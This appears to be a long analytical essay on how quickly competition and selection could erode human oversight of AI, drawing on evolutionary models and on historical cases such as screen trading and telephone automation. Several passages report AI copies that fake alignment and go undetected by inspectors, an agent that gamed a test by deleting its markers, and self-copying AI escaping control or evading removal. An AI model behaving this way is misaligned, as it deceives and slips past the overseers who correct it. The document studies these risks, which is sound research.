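A short calculation gives the time competition takes to replace one practice with another. Suppose firms do an amount R of their work with human review and an amount U without it, and each amount grows at a steady yearly rate. Because growth compounds, it is easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal percentage changes. If ln R rises by 0.05 a year and ln U by 0.15, unreviewed work has a selection advantage, s, of 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 a year.

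The share of work under human oversight is x = R/(R + U), and the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed work, or the odds, is R/U = x/(1 − x). Because ln U grows faster than ln R by s per year, the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln R − ln U, fall by s per year. The share therefore changes at the rate dx/dt = −s·x(1 − x), which is the replicator equation for two types. Mohseni's misaligned AI variants spread according to the same equation, with s = a − σq.

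When 99% of work is under review, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.595. At 1%, the log-odds are −4.595. The difference is 9.19, so the fall from 99% to 1% takes 9.19/s years. The table below uses three illustrative values of s, none of them measured.

| s per year | 99% to 90% | 99% to 50% | 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 120 years | 230 years | 460 years |
| 0.1 | 24 years | 46 years | 92 years |
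| 1 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |

The pressure is constant along each row, but the share doesn't fall at a steady rate. At s = 0.1, it drops by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first year and is still 97% after ten years, but near 50% it drops by 2.5 points a year. The fall takes 46 years longer if only one job in 10,000 goes unreviewed at first, instead of one in 100. Zero is infinitely far away on the logarithmic scale, so any convergence time must specify how close to zero the share has to get.

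Estimating s from the cost of a reviewer also requires knowing how much faster a firm grows, relative to its rivals, when it drops review and saves that cost. If a firm saves 5% of its revenue and pays it all to shareholders, it grows no faster than before, so s is zero. If it uses the saving to undercut its rivals and doubles its sales in a year while theirs stay flat, s is about 0.7.

Imitation can produce the same curve without any firm shrinking. Suppose each firm compares itself with one randomly chosen competitor a year. A firm with review drops it 30% of the time when the competitor has none, and a firm without review adopts it 10% of the time when the competitor has it. The share again follows the replicator equation, with s = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The speed depends on how often firms compare themselves and on the difference between the two switching probabilities.

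### When the advantage changes

If s varies from year to year, the log-odds fall by the sum of the yearly values, and the share has fallen from 99% to 1% when that sum reaches 9.19. An advantage of 0.02 that doubles every ten years completes the fall in about 50 years, compared with 460 if it stays constant. An advantage of 0.1 that halves every ten years never completes it, because its sum over all future time is only 1.44, and the share settles at 96%. If s is 0.1 in four years out of five but scandals make it −0.3 in the fifth, the average is 0.02 and the fall takes 460 years, even though the pressure is against review in most of those years.

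The advantage can also depend on how many firms have already dropped review. It may be greatest when few have done so, because a fast supplier stands out among slow ones, as with s = 0.1x. Or it may grow as more firms drop review, because unreviewed systems save time mainly when they deal with each other, as with s = 0.1(1 − x). In both cases the share of firms that still review, x, takes about 1,080 years to fall from 99% to 1%. But it passes 50% after 56 years in the first case and after 1,026 years in the second, so the convergence time alone is not enough to work out when half of all oversight would be gone.

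### Selection when copies share the same risks

The calculation so far leaves out luck, which matters a great deal when many copies of one system can fail together. Brennan and Lo published a framework for this kind of risk in 2011. Each individual inherits a probability f of taking action a rather than action b, and this probability defines its type. In each generation, all individuals share one of two environmental states, which determines how many offspring each action yields. In a large population of one type, a fraction f takes action a, so the type grows by a factor of f times the offspring from a plus (1 − f) times the offspring from b.

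The growth rate of a type is the average logarithm of that factor over the two states. A plain average would be misleading, because a lineage that doubles in nine generations out of ten and leaves no offspring in the tenth averages 1.8 offspring per generation but is certain to die out. Over many generations, the logarithm of the ratio between two types, divided by the number of generations, approaches the difference between their growth rates. This growth gap is the selection advantage per generation, and multiplying it by the number of generations in a year gives s.

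Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply the framework to AI. They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage consists of copies that share a policy, such as a company's model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. They estimate that this takes three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. In each cycle, a copy either uses all its resources to produce more copies (self-directed behaviour) or gives up a fraction c of them to provide people with a service (aligned behaviour). With probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared weights hits every copy at once, and people then restore some of them.

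If people restore aligned and self-directed copies equally often, alignment dies out. This happens even when aligned systems make humanity richer and better able to support AI, because self-directed ones benefit just as much without bearing the cost. If people restore only aligned copies, and AI cannot repair itself, the best type takes the aligned action with probability p/c, or always if p exceeds c, where p is the chance of a shock in each cycle and c is the cost of the aligned action. With shocks in 5% of cycles and a cost of 10%, the best type takes the aligned action half the time. Some alignment is favored because a lineage that never helps people loses everything in the first shock. This advantage shrinks as AI systems learn to repair themselves. If people also reward aligned copies enough in normal times to cover c, the best type always takes the aligned action.

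Lo and Zhao then ask whether the favoured amount of alignment is enough for people to survive. When AI can outgrow humanity without help and its aligned share stays below a required level, the human population tends to zero. They drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose themselves, and the favoured share exceeded the required level in only 2.4% of them. They stress that this figure is not a probability, since nobody has good estimates of the parameters. The aligned share measures services to people, not human oversight, although the two can decline for similar reasons.

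Lo and Zhao's survival results assume that the AI population is always at its best type, as if selection acted instantly. They call this a time-scale approximation and calculate in an appendix how long selection would take.

### Hundreds of generations or fifty

Suppose the favoured type starts z₀ times as large as a rival, where z₀ is less than 1. Lo and Zhao prove that the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least ln(1/z₀) divided by the growth gap. This is the log-odds calculation with chance added. A type that starts at a thousandth of its rival's size and has a growth gap of 0.01 needs at least 690 generations on average. The formula gives a minimum because the last jump in size usually carries the type past its rival rather than exactly level with it.

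Similar types grow at nearly the same rate. In the example with 5% shocks and a 10% cost, a type that is aligned three quarters of the time grows only about 0.005 per cycle more slowly than the best type, which is aligned half the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, chance typically shifts the ratio between the two types more than accumulated selection does for the first 350 cycles.

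To see how long alignment lasts after human control ends, Lo and Zhao simulated 101 types of AI, from never aligned to always aligned. For 40 cycles, people penalised self-directed behaviour and rewarded aligned behaviour. Then the penalty and reward stopped, and people only restored copies after shocks, favouring aligned ones. Across three sets of parameters, the population's average type took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come within 0.05 of its long-run value. That is 12 to 45 human generations, assuming 50 AI generations per human generation.

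During the first human generation after control ended, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or above in all three cases. The long-run shares were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, and the last is below the one third that people in the model need to survive. An observer could therefore spend an entire career watching well-behaved systems while the population moved toward an aligned share too low for people to survive. Later observers would still have centuries to change how people reward AI.

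Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao find that alignment can erode rapidly. If people help all copies equally, full alignment reduces reproduction by 5% and shocks are rare, a fully aligned type produces 0.95 offspring for each one a self-directed type produces. Over 50 cycles, its size relative to the self-directed type falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value. The growth gap is 0.051, ten times the gap between neighbouring types in the earlier example, because this calculation compares the two most extreme types and assumes that people no longer reward alignment.

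The fast figure is also less dramatic than it seems because it measures the fall in the aligned type's odds, not in its share of the population. If the aligned type starts with 99% of the population, a thirteenfold fall in its odds leaves it with 88%. At the same rate, its share takes 179 cycles to fall from 99% to 1%. The table converts these results to years for the shortest and longest cycles that Lo and Zhao consider.

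| Change | AI generations | Three-month generations | One-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the fully aligned type fall to 0.077 of their starting value | 50 | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| Its share falls from 99% to 1% | 179 | 45 years | 179 years |
| Population approaches its long-run type, fastest case | 600 | 150 years | 600 years |
| Population approaches its long-run type, slowest case | 2,200 | 550 years | 2,200 years |

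Shorter cycles can change where the population ends up as well as how soon it gets there, because p and c are amounts per cycle, as Lo and Zhao point out. The favoured share therefore depends on how long a cycle is. If shocks keep arriving at the same rate per year while cycles become a quarter as long, p falls to a quarter, and so does p/c if c stays the same. With weekly cycles, 600 to 2,200 generations would take 12 to 42 years, but the favoured share could also differ from the one in the table.

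While people remain in control, penalties can make selection much faster. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, alignment reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, and copies judged to be self-directed lose 30% of their offspring. The growth rates they give imply that aligned copies would rise from 1% to 99% of a population shared with self-directed copies in about 51 cycles. If the penalty is 90%, copies that only pretend to be aligned do better than honest ones, because inspectors still penalize some honest copies by mistake. The pretenders would take about 250 cycles to replace the honest copies, and inspectors would detect nothing wrong during that time.

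Lo and Zhao also let the human side evolve. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and the benefits go partly to people who don't check. In each human generation, the log-odds of the share of people who check rise by the private benefit of checking minus a penalty for the effort. That benefit depends on how many others check and on how abundant AI has become, so s varies with both the share and time. If the private benefit is zero and the penalty is, say, 0.05 per generation, the share of checkers takes 184 human generations, or about 4,600 years, to fall from 99% to 1%. Selection through births would be far too slow to matter on its own, but people can give up checking within a few years by copying colleagues who have stopped.

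### Learning and deliberate search

A population can also change because its members improve. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a simpler model. Each generation is in one of two states, and each state rewards a different action. The best type divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each one succeeds. At the start, the first action succeeds 40% of the time, and nearly everyone has the behaviour best suited to that rate. The rate then rises permanently to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is now best.

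Lo and Zhao measure how badly a behaviour f fits a success rate p by the growth it loses per generation, p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Just after the change, the old behaviour loses about 0.081. The mechanisms differ in how the population reduces this loss.

- **Darwinian evolution.** Behaviours stay fixed, and the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other one.
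- **Lamarckian evolution.** Members of the badly adapted lineage also learn, and their descendants inherit what they have learned. In the example, each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the lineage also generates variants of its behaviour. Each one closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best.

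The table gives the average number of generations, across 200,000 simulated histories, before the loss falls to a given fraction of its initial value. It converts the 1% column to years, assuming three-month generations.

| Mechanism | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% | Years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 | 36 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 | 5.5 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
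| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from the rarity of the favoured type, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. With a growth gap of 0.081, a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Each further tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian adaptation never happens in it if nobody has the new behaviour at the start.

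Learning removes this delay, because Lamarckian learners close a tenth of the gap each generation however rare the best behaviour is. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by about 19% each generation. *Instrumental succession* likens the pre-training of language models to Lamarckian inheritance, because patterns that people have acquired and frequently use become part of the model.

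How quickly human oversight declines depends partly on how firms learn. A firm that only copies its competitors can't drop review until it finds one that already has, so such imitation keeps the seed penalty even if it makes s larger. A firm that studies its own costs and error rates can drop review without an example to follow. If most firms did this, oversight could decline everywhere at once, and the long flat start of the replicator curve would disappear.

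Slow learning can make the final approach to the best behaviour slower than under selection alone. In this example, that happens when learners close less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. They become good enough to avoid replacement, but then take a long time to improve further.

Even an unlimited number of variants would still leave about three generations of work, because a variant can close at most half the remaining gap. Variants also save calendar time only if the agent can test them in parallel, since testing them one after another makes each generation longer. Lo and Zhao's example of parallel search is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which roughly 10,000 agents working at once found a solution in about 88 hours.

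All these speeds assume that learners and searchers move in the right direction. Lo and Zhao relax this assumption by giving the evaluator the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target exactly as fast as it would approach the right one, and generating more variants only makes it arrive sooner. It keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true growth loss never disappears. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

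Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages that aim at the right target grow faster, but smaller errors take longer to correct. If the right behaviour is 60% and the evaluator aims for 50%, the growth gap is about 0.02, and a correct lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs roughly 460 generations to become as common as the mistaken one. If the evaluator aims for 58%, the correct lineage needs about 11,000 generations.

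Firms can therefore move quickly away from the long-run equilibrium, contrary to what arguments from equilibrium assume. For example, review might pay for itself by preventing expensive errors, while firms judge it only by its wage bill. Firms keep review in the equilibrium under selection, but firms that search efficiently for lower costs could still abandon it within a few rounds, and it might take generations of firms for selection to remove them. The speed of that change would not indicate the long-run result, and a proof that oversight survives in the long run would give little assurance that firms won't abandon it in the meantime.

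### Breeding or blind selection?

Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI undergoes the kind of evolution these models describe. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI developers, by contrast, decide which systems to train, copy and release.

Boudry and Friederich add that traits arise and spread differently in AI development than in textbook evolution, where offspring inherit traits from a few parents, with small random changes, and nobody plans which variants survive. AI developers borrow from competitors, replace whole designs at once and have some idea of what they are selecting for. Competition need not make the result dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.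 *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them, arguing that people select AI for being useful, which is the opposite of selecting it for selfishness.

Boudry has since given rough numbers for how many generations blind selection would need. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that a desire for dominance would have to come from programmers or from "thousands of generations of blind selection", while *What Does AI Want?* refers to millions of rounds. With three-month cycles, a thousand rounds would take 250 years and a million would take 250,000. For programs that copied themselves every hour, they would take six weeks and 114 years. Boudry derives neither number, and the choice of generation length affects the result more than the choice between a thousand and a million rounds.

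These numbers also concern a different process from the one in the replicator equation, which describes how fast a variant spreads once it exists. Boudry is describing how long evolution would take to build a complicated new drive out of many small changes. Any firm can drop human review tomorrow, without going through such a series of changes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that domestication is a poor model for AI that anyone can copy. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that many users and hobbyists shape which open systems spread, and that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that a harmful trait chosen by a bad actor still comes from human intentions. His answer counters the claim that evolution is blind, but it is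 less reassuring about the outcome, since a trait can spread just as fast when people choose it for bad reasons.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeders can fail, because they can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry accepts the point about testing, but replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because thousands of identical copies of an AI system, unlike a dog, can already be in use when its developers discover that they misjudged it.

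Rana and Singh want regulators to determine which regime a deployment is in by assessing the whole system around a model, not only the model's abilities. The assessment could include the length of a generation and the growth gap between variants, the two numbers needed to calculate the speed of selection.

If Boudry and Friederich are right, change can be fast. A company can replace every copy of a model in a single release. None of the growth gaps in Lo and Zhao's examples could do that in one generation. Improvements can also pass between competing lineages without either dying out. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, and Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming". But people who control reproduction can also stop or reverse a change just as abruptly. Because the speed under domestication depends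 on their decisions, a smooth curve with a constant s may be much too fast or much too slow.

The objection also applies less to the loss of human oversight than to the rise of selfish AI. A firm that deliberately chooses a cheaper system with no reviewer acts as a breeder in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Even if that system is perfectly obedient, the share of work under review still falls. Their airline example does show, however, that s can be negative.

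Their reassurance is conditional, and Boudry thinks it plausible that some self-copying AI systems will eventually escape human control, by accident or because someone releases them. Attempts to remove them could cause very fast selection, which Müller and colleagues compare with the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If each round of removal deletes 90% of ordinary copies but misses a resistant variant, the variant's log-odds rise by 2.3 per round. In six rounds, it goes from one copy in a million to half of the remaining copies.

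Boudry expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, where defenders have kept up for decades. Each new defence changes which variants have the advantage, and the variants that can evade it usually start out rare. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can update faster than a rare variant can spread. With a log-odds gain of 2.3 per round, they would have only a few rounds to do so.

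## How fast has competition removed people and practices in the past?

The selection advantages in the tables above were either invented for illustration or taken from models. Economists have also estimated how quickly badly informed investors lose their money, and there are good records of how quickly machines replaced telephone operators and exchange floor traders. These processes take anywhere from months to centuries. In one case below, the speed rose about a hundredfold within five years.

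### Investors with wrong beliefs

Financial markets are a likely place to find fast selection, because money changes hands constantly and traders can act on a better forecast without building a factory. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) reports that economists proposed that traders who forecast badly gradually lose their wealth to traders who forecast well. Massari elsewhere credits this idea, the market selection hypothesis, to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. The hypothesis is a long-run result, like the claim that competition will eventually remove human oversight.

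Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, tested the hypothesis in a model where some investors know the economy's average growth rate and others are wrong about it. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones vanish in the long run. But in Yan's calibrated model, this process is "excessively slow".

A simple example from Massari helps explain why. Suppose investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, meaning they value a given percentage gain equally however rich they are. The ratio of two investors' consumption then changes in proportion to the ratio of the probabilities they had assigned to what happened. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ and only one investor is wrong about the average, by e, that investor's consumption falls relative to the other's at an average rate of s = e²/2σ² per year.

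If growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, s is 0.056 for an investor who expects 3%, and a 50% share of the economy takes 53 years to shrink to 5%. For an investor who expects 2.5%, the error is half as large, s is 0.014, and the same decline takes four times as long, 212 years.

Yan also found that slight differences in preferences can reverse the outcome. Suppose the investor in the example who expects 2.5% is also more patient, discounting the future by two percentage points a year less than the others. Patience adds 0.02 a year to that investor's log-odds and the mistake subtracts only 0.014, so the mistaken investor ends up owning nearly everything. *Market Selection* shows more generally that the hypothesis holds when either the economy's resources or investors' relative risk aversion is bounded, but does not extend much further.

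Selection is faster when investors trade many assets, because they can misjudge each one. *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden, 2007) found that the time it takes to wipe out irrational investors is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks. If it takes 500 years with one stock, it takes about one year with 500. Yet the paper's calibration to US stock data gave about fifty years, probably because real stocks rise and fall together, so there are far fewer independent bets than stocks. In a later calibration, from *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. If that loss is relative to investors who judge correctly, s is roughly 0.12.

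Luck can hide a real advantage for a long time. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with three kinds of trader. Value investors buy shares that look cheap relative to their dividends, trend followers bet that recent price movements will continue, and noise traders mostly buy and sell for reasons unrelated to price. Averaged over many runs, most starting points lead towards an equilibrium in which all three survive and earn about 2% a year. But in individual runs, the market was often still more than 20% away from that equilibrium after 200 simulated years, and substantial shifts in wealth took longer than a century.

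Scholl and colleagues also calculate how long an observer would need to identify a better strategy. The Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return by the variability of that return, is about 0.5 for holding a broad index of US shares. An observer would need (2/0.1)², or 400, years to confirm at two standard deviations that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is better.

When Scholl and colleagues varied, by a factor of thirty, how strongly profits and losses changed the money in each strategy, the market approached its long-run distribution at roughly the same speed. The amount of noise affected the speed much more, because investors who can't distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one will move money into both.

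### Efficiency and the survival of firms

Selection among ordinary firms works partly through closure. Earlier studies of which firms close measured productivity by revenue, which combines a producer's efficiency with the prices it can charge. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so measuring productivity by revenue understates their efficiency. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand both affect survival, and that the earlier studies had understated both effects. A firm with expensive human reviewers could therefore outlive a cheaper rival if enough customers want reviewed work.

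Closure alone usually removes a practice slowly. If 6% of firms with reviewers closed each year and 5% of firms without them did, and nothing else differed, s would be about 0.01, and the share of firms with reviewers would take nearly 900 years to fall from 99% to 1%. But customers can switch suppliers much faster than suppliers go bankrupt, and at least one market has good records of both the cost difference and how fast customers switched.

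### From the trading floor to the screen

In the 1990s, traders could buy and sell Bund futures (contracts on ten-year German government bonds) on two competing exchanges. One was the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), where traders shouted and signalled on a trading floor, a system called open outcry. The other was an electronic exchange that a consortium of German banks had founded in 1990 and that later became Eurex. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, estimates that the labour and equipment for trading cost about a third as much on an automated exchange as on a trading floor.

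Despite this saving, the German exchange had only 24% of the market by 1993 and about 35% at the beginning of 1997. Traders prefer a busy market because a large order moves the price less there, and this protected London. German banks supplied most of the early business on the electronic exchange and kept it going until London's advantage narrowed. In March 1997, the US futures regulator allowed Eurex to install terminals in the United States. By November, a large order moved the price about as much on Eurex as in London.

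In January 1998, Eurex made additional trades free for medium and large traders. LIFFE didn't cut its fees until late March. Eurex had 56.5% of the market by the end of January, according to The Independent's *The end of Liffe as we know it*. It had over 95% by July and over 99.9% by October. Pirrong estimates that a difference of about 3% in total trading costs was enough to tip the market.

Between 1993 and the start of 1997, the log-odds of Eurex's share rose by about 0.15 a year. At that rate, Eurex would have taken about 24 more years to reach 95%, but it got there in 18 months. Its advantage grew with its share, because each trader who left London made it a worse place to trade for those who remained.

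LIFFE survived by adopting electronic trading, as its competitor had. Jörg Franke, a director of the German stock exchange, had predicted that London would "change to the electronic system ultimately", without giving a date. In March 1998, LIFFE announced an electronic system that would run alongside the floor by the end of 1999. Traders soon left the floor, and The Independent's *Bleak futures for Liffe locals as pits close* reports that their coloured jackets almost disappeared from the pavements around the exchange.

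In Chicago, the same change took about twenty years. *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading* (1995) reports that the electronic system Globex then handled only 6,000 contracts a day, and that a senior figure at the Chicago Board of Trade doubted it could cope with the floor's volume. By the time CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York, open outcry had fallen to 1% of the company's futures volume.

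Part of the delay came from exchange members, who stood to lose from electronic trading. InvestmentNews' *Pits Are Now the Pits* explains that memberships were valuable because traders in the pit learned things that outsiders did not, so daytime electronic trading was a "politically and emotionally charged minefield". New exchanges had no such members to satisfy, and Gorham (2011) notes that the earliest electronic exchanges were generally new ones rather than converted trading floors.

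### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

Telephone operators once connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical replacement in 1889, and independent telephone companies soon began to use it. AT&T, whose Bell System dominated the industry, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919. AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

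In 1920, 2% of Bell telephones were automatic, according to *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), a Purple Motes blog post that draws on federal statistics. Feigenbaum and Gross put the share at 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The table uses these shares, and those for Bund futures, to calculate s in the machine's favour, which is the yearly rise in the log-odds of the machine's share.

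| Change | Period | Machine share | s per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bund futures, floor to screen | 1993 to January 1997 | 24% to 35% | about 0.15 |
| | January 1997 to January 1998 | 35% to 56.5% | about 0.8 |
| | January to July 1998 | 56.5% to over 95% | over 5 |
| | July to October 1998 | 95% to over 99.9% | about 16 |
| Bell telephones, operator to dial | 1920 to 1930 | 2% to 32% | 0.31 |
| | 1930 to 1940 | 32% to 60% | 0.12 |

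Unlike the shift to screen trading, which accelerated, the shift to automatic telephone switching slowed down. At the pace of the 1920s, 95% of Bell telephones would have been automatic by 1942, but according to Purple Motes, only 75% of all US telephones were automatic in 1950. In 1940, Rose Sullivan told a congressional committee that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38 years.

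AT&T knew about automatic equipment and had been testing it since the early 1900s. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay in adopting it to how many other activities depended on the operators. Operators timed calls for billing, helped callers who were lost and handled emergencies. Callers also asked operators for exchanges by name, which they could not dial until AT&T added letters to the numbers on the dial. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialing.

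Feigenbaum and Gross describe this problem with a model in which automating a task reduces costs by α/2, and using the same technology in two connected tasks saves a further β. If β is larger than α/2, a firm that automates only the central task loses money however cheap the machine is, so it has to wait until automating everything is profitable.

This accounts for the late start, but the slow spread afterward had more to do with the size of towns. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so operators' work became far more complicated as a city grew, and machines saved the most money in the largest cities. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, but only 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. The Depression reduced new conversions, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped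 them.

The national shift to dial was gradual, but most smaller cities switched everyone at once, often after months of preparation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% immediately after the switch and stayed down. Women who had already been operators were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who did were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Later generations of young women were as likely to work as before, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew.

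Employment totals showed little of this. The telephone industry employed about 208,000 women in 1922 and 203,000 in 1937, although AT&T had converted much of its network in between. Call volume had grown by more than a third, and operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Similarly, the number of people who review AI decisions could stay constant for years while the share of decisions they review falls steeply.

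### Technology across countries

Broader data can show whether the long delays for telephone operators and floor traders are unusual. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated a model with data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a great deal and was shorter for newer technologies.

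After a technology is adopted, its use still has to spread. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that for a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that technologies do not spread along a logistic (S-shaped) curve once the data include how intensively people use them. The replicator equation produces a logistic curve when s is constant, so the changing values of s in the table above may be the normal case.

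In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) add that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but falling further behind in how much they eventually use it. Likewise, two countries could start letting AI approve loans in the same year but end up with very different shares of loans approved without human review.

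### What carries over to human oversight

These people lost their jobs without their organisations going bankrupt. LIFFE lost its largest contract to a competitor but stayed in business by adopting screens. AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the period and converted its own exchanges. State postal organisations ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, where the change took from 1912 to 1976 and from 1912 to 1991 respectively. Managers' decisions were the main cause in each case, so estimates based on how quickly inefficient firms or investors disappear probably overstate how long it would take to remove human oversight.

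The AT&T case also complicates the claim that competition removes people. Feigenbaum and Gross think competition might have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer customers to share the cost of new equipment. They cite a study which found that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. This argument applies when a firm must make a large investment before it can drop human review. If the firm only has to stop paying for the review, more competition should speed up the change.

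These two cases should be treated with caution. They are famous because machines replaced the workers, and a fair sample would also include jobs that people expected machines to take over but that machines never did. Operators and floor traders also mostly did the work themselves, whereas oversight means checking work done by someone or something else. After a city changed to dial, its telephone companies employed somewhat more managers and service inspectors, and the number of workers per manager fell by about 13, from an average of about 22 across the sample. AI may not bring a similar increase in human supervision, since it can do much of the inspecting too, but the loss of a job to a machine is not in itself evidence that oversight has declined.

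Oversight of AI could disappear much faster than telephone operators did. AT&T had to rewire buildings and replace telephones, while a firm can often remove an approval step by changing a setting. A software supplier could change that setting for thousands of firms in one update, whereas AT&T converted its network city by city. And if AI systems can rewrite the billing software and training manuals themselves, firms may need far less time to change the connected activities that delayed AT&T for decades.

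Other features of human review could slow its removal. A human signature often determines who is liable for a mistake, what an insurer will cover and whether a regulator will accept the result, so review may be as entangled with the rest of a business as the switchboard was. Removing review from one step could cost more than it saves if courts, insurers and customers still expect it. Reviewers' professions may also resist, as the traders in Chicago did, although most reviewers have less power over their employers than exchange members had.

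Firms also have trouble telling whether review pays. Suppose it costs 1% of revenue a year, and without it a firm has a 5% chance each year of an error that costs 30% of revenue. Review is worth having, since it prevents an average loss of 1.5% of revenue a year. But 60% of the firms that drop it will have no such error in the first ten years, and they will look more profitable than firms that kept it. Competitors who copy the most profitable firms would then drop review too. Massari gives a similar example in which a trader always copies whoever has done best so far. Because the leaders keep changing, the trader always copies them slightly late, and the accumulated losses eventually ruin him even though trading is free.

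An insurer covering a thousand of these firms would see about fifty errors in the first year and could charge more to cover unreviewed work. That works only if the errors are independent. If all the firms use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, in one year out of twenty, the insurer would learn what review was worth no sooner than a single firm would.

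## How fast are people handing decisions to AI now?

Nobody keeps a record of the decisions people hand to AI comparable to telephone companies' records of which exchanges had gone automatic. Historians can use those records to reconstruct the decline of telephone operators. The available figures on AI cover three different things: use, autonomy and the removal of human oversight. Use means that a person or firm works with AI at all, and autonomy is how much an AI system does before a person steps in.

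Growth in AI use or autonomy doesn't show that human oversight is falling. A bank could have AI prepare every loan application and let it work for an hour at a time without interruption, while a loan officer still decides each case. Such growth does make it possible for oversight to fall, because a bank can stop reviewing AI decisions only once AI is making them.

### Use

Between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. A firm counts as a user if it has used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to polish an advertisement counts as much as a lender whose software approves loans. Large firms use AI more,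 and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%.

Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services. Poleg, who charts the series, warns against treating the jump that came with the new wording as growth. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that, under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Because the share was still around a tenth, its log-odds rose by a little over 0.5 that year. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% in the winter to 21% in the second quarter, which is also a rise in log-odds of about 0.5 a year, though based on only five months of data.

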